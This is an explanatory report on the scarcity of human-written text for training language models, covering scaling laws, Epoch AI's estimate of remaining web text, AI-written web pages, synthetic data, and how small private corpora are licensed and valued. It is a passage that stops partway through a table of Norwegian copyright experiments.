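# Text scarcity in language model training and the market for small private and archival corpora

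## What text does in training, and what it means to sell it

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. For years most of that text came from the public web, where anyone with the machines to collect it could get it for free. The largest training runs now use more than twenty trillion words, and the research group Epoch AI has forecast that usable public text will run out. Developers have therefore taken an interest in text that was never on the web, such as library books, publishers' back issues, and companies' stored email and chat. Some owners of such text have begun to sell it.

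### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In English, 100 words make about 125 tokens. Different models use different software to split text, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi, notes that the smallest model splits the same text into more tokens than the others do. Its vocabulary has about 64,000 tokens, while the others have about 250,000.

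Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The training software takes a passage, has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the K2-Horizon report, pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and general command of language and uses most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

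Post-training follows pretraining and shapes what the model does with what it has learned. Part of it consists of worked examples, which came to about 330 billion tokens for K2-Horizon, or roughly 2 percent of its pretraining total. Another part sets tasks for the model to attempt in a practice environment, such as a simulated workplace, search engine or customer. A program scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

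*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes a market with two segments, priced differently. Developers want volume for pretraining, and they pay premium prices for carefully selected material in post-training. A company's records of how its staff handled complaints would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining set, but they might be worth a good deal more as raw material for post-training examples and tasks.

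### Why more computing power has called for more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan advised using most of any increase to make the model bigger. With ten times the computing power, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers more or less followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

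Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that a model's parameters and training tokens should double together. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the errors. The formula has three parts: a minimum error that remains because language can't be predicted perfectly, an error that shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and an error that shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Using the whole computing budget for more parameters leaves the error from too little text almost unchanged.

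To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The models behind the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters, so this tested whether the rule held at a larger scale. Dividing 1.4 trillion by 70 billion gives the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

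The rule also determines how fast the demand for text grows. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so if the two rise in proportion, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires ten times as much text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers trust such rules with expensive training runs because the fitted curves hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small models to predict how large ones will perform.

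Developers no longer aim for twenty tokens per parameter, and the changes since have mostly been toward more text. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters on any one token, and developers count tokens against that active fraction. The technical report on Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) puts the efficient range at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but describes main runs at 500 to 1,000. The company exceeds the efficient range on purpose, because a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run once millions of people are using it.

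More computing power also makes lower-ranked text worth including. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained to compare ways of selecting web text. Small runs did best on the top 3 percent of the text, while runs with a thousand times the computing budget did best on around the top 30 percent.

Developers disagree about how much training text people need to write. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's main corpus are synthetic, meaning a model wrote them. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from the text it collected. If the K2-Horizon approach prevails, human text will lose some of its scarcity value, at least as bulk training data.

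### From one novel to thirty-three trillion tokens

A novel of 100,000 words is 125,000 tokens. If twenty people at a firm each type 500 words a day into the company chat, 250 working days a year, they produce 12.5 million words in five years, or about 15.6 million tokens. A library that scans a million books the length of the novel has 125 billion tokens, and perhaps twice that if many of its books are long scholarly works.

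Free collections are much larger than these. Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled from text that is out of copyright or under open licences, holds about 2 trillion tokens. The largest sets are those used to train leading models, with 30 trillion tokens for Microsoft AI's model and 33 trillion for the larger of the two V4 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026).

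| Body of text | Tokens | Share of a 33-trillion-token set |
|---|---|---|
| One novel | 125,000 | 0.0000004 percent |
| Five years of chat at a firm of twenty | 15.6 million | 0.00005 percent |
| One million scanned library volumes | 125 to 250 billion | 0.4 to 0.8 percent |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 6 percent |
| Pretraining run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 100 percent |

The bottom three sizes are calculated from round numbers and are accurate to within a factor of about two. The top one is a developer's own count and may include text the model trained on more than once. Developers usually disclose how much text they used, but say little about what it contained and seldom disclose whose it was. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. It included the size of the pretraining data for 37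 of them, but an adequate breakdown by subject for only three.

A corpus is a body of text collected for training. A small corpus comes from a single owner and would add less than about 1 percent to the tokens in a leading model's pretraining set. DeepSeek's set has 33 trillion tokens, which puts the limit at 330 billion. By this definition, a million-volume library and the chat logs of a twenty-person firm are both small. Neither would meaningfully increase the volume of text for a buyer who already has 33 trillion tokens, so the buyer would have to want it for its content. The library is close enough to the limit that the choice of model matters. K2-Horizon's set has 22 trillion tokens, which lowers the limit to 220 billion, and a million-volume library of long books would exceed that.

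### Sale, licence and taking

A developer can get text by buying it, licensing it, or taking it without paying. A sale transfers the text to the buyer permanently. Under a licence, the owner keeps the text and permits the developer to use it, usually for a set period and purpose. The owner can grant the same permission to others if the licence is non-exclusive, but not if it is exclusive.

Owning a copy of a text doesn't mean owning the rights to it. Someone who buys a paperback, for example, cannot print more copies. A company that sells its email archive is selling messages that its employees wrote, often to people outside the company who never agreed to the sale. The writers may not receive any of the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only seven of 24 major deals for text, images, sound and other data paid the original creators.

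Most pretraining text has come by the third route. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) says that pretraining routinely uses copyrighted web pages, often without payment to the people who wrote them. It cites an estimate that paying those writers even low wages would cost billions of dollars. Many rights holders have objected, some in court, and the number of websites blocking AI companies' web crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023.

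Some free text comes with an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of text that was either openly licensed or out of copyright, and trained two models of 7 billion parameters on it. These performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. The result is modest, since today's leading models are much larger, but it means that anyone selling ordinary prose is competing with a large supply of decent free prose.

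### Why one text can have many buyers

A hundred developers can train on the same archive, and each has all of it. Economists call such a good non-rival, unlike an apple, which only one person can eat. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma this creates for an owner, since sharing data unlocks value but gives competitors the same advantage.

The best-known analysis is a 2020 model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. In the model, consumption produces data as a by-product, and firms use that data to improve their products. When firms own the data, they use it themselves but sell little of it for fear of helping a competitor, so society gets less use from it than it could. When consumers own the data and can sell it to many firms, the outcome is close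 to the best possible. Banning sales can leave people worse off than either arrangement.

The good result depends on selling being cheap, which matters a lot for small corpora. An owner whose text would sell for a few hundred dollars cannot pay a lawyer to draft a contract for each buyer.

Text can be sold to many buyers, but an exclusive deal limits it to one. *A Conceptual Marketplace Model for IoT Generated Personal Data* (2019), a proposal about data from connected devices, describes a deal in which the seller promises not to license the data to anyone else and the buyer promises not to resell it. Buyers pay more for exclusivity partly because they want an advantage over rivals. Suppose an archive of insurance claims is worth $100,000 to a developer whose rivals lack it, but only $40,000 to each of three developers who all have it. The owner earns more by selling to all three, for $120,000.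 If shared access is worth only $25,000 each, three sales bring in $75,000 and the exclusive deal earns more. An owner who can find only one interested buyer gives up little by promising exclusivity, and small owners may often be in that position.

But buyers have to believe the promise, and nothing in a text file shows how many other people have a copy. Wang and colleagues describe research on "data dilution", in which early buyers offer less because they expect the seller to sell the same data again. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a proposal for valuing company data under accounting rules, likewise warns that a non-exclusive licence may lose value with each further licence the owner grants.

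Sellers of text already on the web are in an even weaker position. Microsoft AI removes near-duplicates within and across its sources before training, so an archive that its crawler has already collected adds nothing new. A private archive that has never been online can most credibly be sold as exclusive, but its contents are often the most awkward.

### A price, and a market

Deals take many forms, so comparing them requires a common unit. The price per million tokens is the amount the buyer paid divided by the size of the corpus in millions of tokens. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays $10 for a 100,000-word book containing 125,000 tokens. The price is $10 divided by 0.125, or $80 per million tokens. At that rate, a 33-trillion-token pretraining set would cost about $2.6 billion, so a developer who pays it must either consider the book better than the free alternatives or be buying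 very few books.

The figure leaves out what the buyer spends on scanning, cleaning and checking rights. It does not distinguish a three-year licence from a permanent sale, and for a non-exclusive licence it counts only one buyer's payment, though the owner may be collecting several. Differences in terms alone may explain a twofold gap between two deals, but a hundredfold gap needs further explanation.

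A market requires more than a price. It needs repeated trades between many sellers and several buyers, at prices others can learn from. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected publicly reported deals from 2020 to 2025 and found mostly one buyer and one seller negotiating terms from scratch, usually in private. Microsoft AI, for example, acquires datasets from outside suppliers under confidentiality terms and does not publish a full list of them. Such deals can involve hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the next owner may still not know what price to ask.

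People constantly quarreled over the quality of grain until standard grades allowed them to trade it on exchanges like the Chicago Board of Trade. Text has a problem that grain did not, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, because a buyer who inspects a corpus closely enough to judge it could keep a copy. It is unclear whether owners of small corpora are moving beyond one-off private deals to anything like a market, and if so, for which kinds of text and at what price per million tokens.

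## Epoch AI's estimate of how much public text is left

Anyone selling an archive competes with free text. If developers can collect another hundred trillion tokens from the web for free, few of them will pay much for fifteen million. The best-known estimate of how much public text is left comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly nine times the training set for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It forecasts that the largest training runs will need all of it by about 2028. The estimate is simple enough to reproduce with a calculator, but some of its parts are much more certain than others.

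### Counting the tokens on the web

Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the number of pages in Google's search index, which Google doesn't publish. They chose 100 words, measured how common each one was in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

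The hundred words produced a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimates also depended on the search method, because Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same word.

The next two numbers are better known. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that underlies most open training sets. In its samples the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, once the code that lays out the page is gone. A byte is roughly one English letter, and a token takes up about four of them. So:

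250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is 510 trillion tokens, higher than the 440 trillion that simple multiplication gives. Villalobos and colleagues gave each quantity a range, drew values from those ranges at random in a simulation, and reported the median result. The ranges are lopsided. The page count, estimated at 250 billion, might be less than half that or nearly five times as high, and a token might be as short as two bytes but no longer than five. Both ranges push the median above the simple product, but the difference is small compared with the 95 percent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

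They also estimated one smaller and one larger body of text.

| Body of text | Median, trillions of tokens | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Common Crawl holds about 75 billion distinct addresses, which comes to 130 trillion tokens at the same 7,000 bytes per page and four bytes per token. The estimate for the whole web is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that amount by the number of internet users in each of the other years and added up the years. The total includes text that search engines can't reach, such as posts behind a login, so it is an upper bound on the size of the indexed web.

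### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion usable ones

The effective stock is the amount of public text left after removing low-quality text, adjusted for repeated training on the rest. Both adjustments are judgements about training, and each changes the estimate by a large factor.

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and near-copies, and models often do better without it. In one experiment that Epoch relied on, Marion and colleagues used ordinary filters to cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size. They got the best model by then discarding half of what remained, leaving 10 percent of the original. From this and other results, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable. The share probably depends on the size of the training run, since larger runs can use lower-ranked text.

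Training on the same text more than once, by contrast, increases the effective supply. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on repeated text and estimated how much new text would have produced an equally good model. They put the greatest possible gain at between 3 and 15 times the size of the original set. Each extra pass teaches the model less than the one before, so reaching 15 would waste a lot of computation. Most developers were making between one and four passes, so Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of the range to five.

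If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, that leaves about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition raises the total to 300 trillion. The lowest assumptions (10 percent usable, threefold gain) give about 150 trillion, and the highest (40 percent usable, fivefold gain) give about 1,000 trillion. Epoch's own 90 percent range is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Epoch's earlier forecast shows how much depends on these settings. In 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It assumed that good training text had to be about half books, papers and other curated writing, which left only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, which multiplied the stock by five. Training on the same text repeatedly multiplied it again by two to five. The web barely changed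 in the two years between the forecasts, but the estimate of how much of it a developer could use rose.

### When the largest training sets reach the limit

Epoch forecast demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. The first extends the past growth of training sets, whose size increased by a factor of about 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024.

The second works from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6 × N × D operations. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter means that N = D/20. Putting the second expression into the first gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives:

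D = √(20/6 × C)

Epoch expected the largest run of 2028 to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Multiplying that by 20/6 gives 1.67 × 10²⁹, and the square root is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 410 trillion tokens.

Extrapolating the trend gives much the same result. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest disclosed training sets of 2024. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year from there, they reach 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and just under 500 trillion in 2028. They pass 300 trillion in the second half of 2027 and 400 trillion around the start of 2028. Epoch also assumed the stock could grow by up to 10 percent a year, which is probably why its supply and demand curves meet nearer 400 trillion than 300 trillion.

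The median year of exhaustion is 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032. The range is narrow, even though the estimated stock of text could be off by a factor of three in either direction, because demand grows so fast that errors in supply have little effect on the date. If the stock were ten times larger, developers on this trend would exhaust it only 2.6 years later.

The forecast is more sensitive to how many tokens developers train on per parameter. The formula uses the Chinchilla ratio of 20, but many developers deliberately use more, which Epoch calls overtraining. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model had 214 tokens per parameter, nearly eleven times that ratio. For a fixed amount of computing power, raising the ratio fivefold multiplies the text needed by the square root of five, or about 2.2. On Epoch's trend that is a little less than a year's growth, so the projected date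 for running out of text moves from 2028 to 2027. Raising the ratio a hundredfold takes ten times the text and moves the date to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues also used a simple economic model to estimate how much overtraining would be profitable for a developer that earns money from each token its customers buy. The profitable amount ranged from almost none to a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Nobody outside the companies knows those responses well, so the exercise mostly shows that a wide range of overtraining could make business sense.

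### Private messages, closed platforms and hired writers

To account for text on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the tokens on a few large sites and divided each figure by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and 3.6 percent of traffic, implies about 3,000 trillion for the whole web. Twitter implies 1,370 trillion, Instagram 580 trillion, and Reddit, which they included as a check because it is public, 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which they expected to be right only to within a factor of ten.

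Messaging apps hold a similar amount. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which at 4.5 tokens each is about 165 trillion tokens a year and over a quadrillion in total. The true figure may be higher, because the average message in the sample Epoch AI used had 5.66 words, or about seven tokens by Epoch's own rule of 0.8 words per token. Email adds perhaps 625 trillion tokens a year, if one message in ten is unique and has 50 words.

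Adding the closed platforms and messages to a generous estimate of the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens, and would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would gain even that much time. Training on private messages would be a grave violation of the writers' privacy and would probably bring lawsuits. Social media text is probably worse than ordinary web text. The text is also divided among rival companies, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. A market could conceivably overcome this last obstacle, since a company that won't pool its text with competitors might still sell it, but the privacy objection is much harder to resolve with payment.

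Epoch AI also estimated the cost of paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day of the year would produce 70 trillion words, about the scale of Common Crawl, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At $300 billion, the text would cost about $3,400 per million tokens, more than forty times what a developer pays for the words in a $10 novel. So hiring writers can make sense for small amounts of unusual text, but it can't supply pretraining text in bulk.

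### How the forecast looks at the end of 2026

On Epoch's trend, the largest training sets should now have about 86 trillion tokens, but the largest disclosed sets have only 30 to 33 trillion. Smaller developers use less. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion.

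The largest training sets grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 33 trillion in about two years, or roughly 1.5 times a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032, at the far end of Epoch's range. The hundredfold-overtraining scenario, in which the text runs out in 2025, has not happened.

This isn't a conclusive refutation, because the developers with the most computing power don't disclose their training sets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens but notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the figures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that training sets for general-purpose models had recently been growing 2.7-fold a year, a little faster than the older trend.

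The disclosed runs also used far less computing power than the forecast assumed. Microsoft AI's main runs use 25 to 50 times as many tokens per active parameter as the Chinchilla rule. With that ratio and the company's 30 trillion tokens, Epoch's formula gives about 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times fewer than the forecast's 2028 run. A company can overtrain heavily and still leave most of the web's text unused if its pretraining run is modest.

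Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", as Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quoted him from The Verge. He also compared training data to fossil fuel, which is formed once and then burned, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less worried in 2023, when he gave a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would stall the growth of AI systems.

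Sutskever's claim looks wrong when compared with the full stock of 510 trillion tokens, but much more plausible when compared with the part that developers can easily get. Common Crawl has 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of them are usable, one pass through the usable text is 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and the largest disclosed training sets fall within that range. Developers who want more have to crawl the web more thoroughly than Common Crawl does, accept lower-quality text, or train on the same text more than once. Some developers already use the same sources. About 70 percent of Motif 3's text came from data collections that Nvidia publishes for free, and Instella-MoE's web text came from one of those collections.

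Websites are also blocking crawlers, and Stanford HAI says the volume of openly available training text is still declining. On Epoch's trend, if a quarter of the usable stock were lost, developers would run out only about four months sooner. Blocking also mostly stops new collection, since developers keep the text they have already gathered. It probably reduces the quality of the available text more than the quantity, because owners who believe their text is worth paying for have the most reason to block.

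### AI text on the web

The web is still growing, but AI is writing a good deal of the new material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. It estimated that AI had written or edited text on 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

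Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes in both directions, so Visokay and colleagues estimated its error rates and corrected for them. They used pages from before ChatGPT to see how often the detectors flagged human writing, and labelled test texts to see how often they missed AI writing. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, counted the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for errors. The detector flagged 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, but more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. A likely reason Pew's overall figure is lower than Visokay and colleagues' is that Pew didn't correct for missed AI texts. Language can't explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages.

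Both studies measured all the pages on the web at one time, old and new. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, looked only at new English-language articles. It ran three detectors on 55,400 of them and classed about half as mainly AI-written, a share that has stayed roughly flat since early 2025. The findings are reasonably consistent, because if AI writes half of what appears each year, its share of all pages will keep climbing for years as older pages disappear.

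AI text has spread unevenly, in a way that helps developers. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, showed signs of AI, compared with 27.5 percent on the least linked sites, which are mostly small businesses, clubs and personal pages. The least linked sites have about 70 percent of the pages and account for nearly 80 percent of the increase. Pew found signs of AI in only about 1 percent of pages on .edu and .gov addresses.

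This barely changes Epoch's date, since Epoch already expected the web to grow slowly, but it makes recent text harder to trust as human. A developer can discard whatever a detector flags, but will lose some human writing and keep some AI writing. The other option is to use only old text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used only pages archived before 2023 to get human-written text for its experiments. Text reliably dated to before ChatGPT therefore has a selling point that it lacked in 2021, which is one attraction of older printed books.

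### Does a shortage hold developers back?

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Epoch estimate, said in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* that without more data, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers kept building larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, the models would still improve for another three to six years before progress leveled off. The total gain would match that of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power when data isn't scarce, but achieving it would take between a hundred and a thousand times more computing power.

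*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it as undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would improve them, but developers disagree about how much they can do with the text they have.

The cheapest way to stretch the supply of text is to train on it repeatedly, but newer evidence for this is weaker than the 2023 work. Roberts and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 5 billion human-written tokens, and its error increased after three passes. That was a severe test, with fewer than two tokens of distinct text per parameter, and a model with hundreds of tokens per parameter may tolerate repetition better. Still, Epoch's estimate assumes that repeated passes at least triple the effective stock. If they only doubled it, the effective stock would be 200 trillion tokens and the projected exhaustion date would be about half a year earlier.

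Synthetic data could be far more plentiful than human-written text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is unclear whether a model can learn anything from another model's writing that it couldn't have learned from the original human text.

The best-known reason for doubt is model collapse. A model reproduces common patterns well but rare ones badly. If a second model trains on its output, and a third on the second's, each generation loses more of the unusual material, and the writing becomes uniform and unrealistic. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. Stanford HAI recounts later work which found that a model can avoid collapse if real text stays in the training data, so collapse is mainly a danger for developers who replace human text altogether. Developers generally don't do this, but it could happen by accident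 if AI-written web pages end up in training sets unnoticed.

Avoiding model collapse doesn't make synthetic text an adequate substitute for real text. In its 2026 review, Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five to ten times, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone.

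Roberts and colleagues published more encouraging results in October 2026. They mixed educational web pages with versions that a small model, SmolLM2, had rewritten as tutorials, tables, question lists or mathematical explanations. They trained models on eleven mixtures, from no rewrites to all rewrites, and fitted a formula that included the computation used for rewriting. The formula predicted that a much larger training run would do best on general web text if rewrites made up 32 percent of the training data. They trained four models at that size, and the one with 32 percent rewrites had the lowest error. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training computation, so a model can surpass the one that wrote part of its training text.

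For mathematics and code, the formula favoured rewrites alone once the computing budget was large enough. For general prose, the best share of rewrites levelled off at about a third, even though the experiment assumed an unlimited supply of human text and the rewriting model was already available. Some of the benefit also came indirectly from human writing. SmolLM2, the rewriting model, had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including better collections of mathematics and code than the web pages it was rewriting, and its rewrites passed on some of what it had learned.

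Developers have gone ahead before the argument is settled, some with synthetic text and some, like Microsoft AI, without it. Rewriting could also enlarge the supply of usable text. Standard filters discard much of the web text that crawlers collect, and *RePro* (2025) proposes training a model to rewrite web text faithfully enough to recycle it. Epoch counts 60 to 90 percent of the web as unusable. If rewriting could recover a quarter of that, the usable share would roughly double.

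Developers can also manage with less text by selecting it better. Stanford HAI argues that gains now come increasingly from cleaning and choosing text. Its main example is Olmo 3, an open model whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting for quality. Stanford HAI calls Olmo 3 competitive with much larger models, which is slightly generous, since in its own chart Olmo 3 scored about 78 percent on a mathematics competition where the leading models scored above 90. Villalobos and colleagues expected little from selection, because in the experiments they had seen, it helped less than tripling the amount of text.

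The biggest change since 2024 is that developers use more of their computing power for the part of post-training that scores a model's attempts at tasks, which has produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. The attempts serve as training data, so more computing power produces more data. Epoch AI therefore expects that human-written text may run out by 2030 but that data in general will not. It projects that the largest model in 2030 will be trained with 1,000 times the computing power of 2025's leading models. Under the square-root rule, that would require about 32 times as much text, or 470 trillion tokens for a developer who started with 15 trillion. Epoch AI thinks synthetic data, images and video can fill the gap.

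This would change what developers look for in human text. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable, especially hard problems whose solutions are easy to check and material in areas with little public text, such as less common programming languages. It admits there is little evidence for this yet. It also notes that developers have less reason to collect a text if their model can find it with a search tool. That would lower the value of almost anything already online, but not of an archive that search engines haven't reached.

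## Experiments on what one more small corpus adds to a model

The price of a fifteen-million-token corpus depends more on its marginal value than on forecasts that public text will run out in 2028 or 2032. Marginal value is the improvement in a model, or in its developer's profit, from adding one more corpus to the text the developer already has. Measurements of it seem to contradict each other. Meta has argued that one book makes no detectable difference to a model, while a Stanford group used a collection about as long as ten novels to raise a model's test score by nearly 17 percentage points. Both can be right because Meta and the Stanford group tested different things.

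### Leaving a corpus out and dividing the credit

The most direct way to value a corpus is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare their scores. This takes an extra training run for every corpus, and it can badly undervalue text that overlaps with the rest of the training data.

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer tax questions and can get three corpora: two textbooks covering the same law, and an archive of letters from a tax office. Training on either textbook raises the model's score by 6 points, and adding the other doesn't raise it further. The letters add 3 points alone, but 6 if the model has also trained on a textbook, which explains the terms the letters use. All three together add 12 points.

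Suppose a developer adds two textbooks and a collection of letters to a model's training data, and its test score rises by 12 points. Leaving out either textbook alone doesn't change the score, because the other covers the same material. Leaving out the letters lowers it by 6 points. This method therefore gives each textbook a value of zero, and the values of the three corpora add up to only half of the improvement they produced.

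The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings, avoids this. It is the average number of points a corpus adds across every order in which the developer could add the corpora.

| Order of adding | First textbook | Second textbook | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First textbook, second textbook, letters | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First textbook, letters, second textbook | 6 | 0 | 6 |
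| Second textbook, first textbook, letters | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second textbook, letters, first textbook | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Letters, first textbook, second textbook | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Letters, second textbook, first textbook | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **5** |

The averages add up to the full 12 points, and the two textbooks split the credit for what they have in common. In general, if v(S) is the score of a model trained on a set of corpora S, a corpus's Shapley value is the average of v(S with the corpus) − v(S) over all orders of adding the corpora, where S is the set added before it in each order.

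This is difficult because the developer needs a score for every combination of corpora, and each score requires its own training run. Three corpora have eight combinations, counting the empty one, but twenty have about a million. Researchers therefore use shortcuts such as the influence estimate, which approximates how the model's parameters would have differed if a passage had counted slightly less in training, and how much less likely a given answer would then have been. According to Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, many of these methods are still impractical for large language models. Methods that need less computation compare the wording of an answer with the training text, and are probably too inaccurate to decide who gets paid. An influence estimate also assumes that all the other text stays in place, so it has the same problem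 with the two textbooks.

### One book, and nearly every book in Norwegian

Thirteen authors sued Meta in 2023 for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta argued that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model's performance. It put the effect at less than 0.06 percent on standard benchmarks, which it considered no different from noise.

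That figure is a limit on what the benchmarks can detect, and probably not a good estimate of what a book is worth. On a test with 1,000 questions, 0.06 percent is less than one question. If every book added that much, about 1,700 books would double a model's score. Developers have trained on far more books than that without such a gain, so the average book must add much less. The test also can't distinguish a useful book from a useless one.

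Meta also tested adding many books at once. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's performance on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by 4.5 percent. Adding only the fiction improved it by 6 percent. So the books had a measurable effect together, even if Meta could have removed any one of them without a noticeable change.

Norway ran a larger experiment because its government wanted to know whether to compensate authors. The culture ministry asked the National Library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers, to find out what copyrighted text contributes to a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The base set had 40 billion words from web pages, code, government reports and older works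 out of copyright. The extended set, 82 billion words in total, added 26 billion words from publishers' books and newspapers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion.

Researchers trained one model with 7 billion parameters on the base set and another on the extended set. Both used the same amount of computation, so the first model went through its set about three times and the second about twice. The model trained on the extended set scored 6.7 percent higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. To separate the effects of the different kinds of text, the researchers then trained the finished base model further on one kind at a time.

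| Text added to the base model | Billions of words | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4 percent |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2 percent |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5 percent |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.4 percent |

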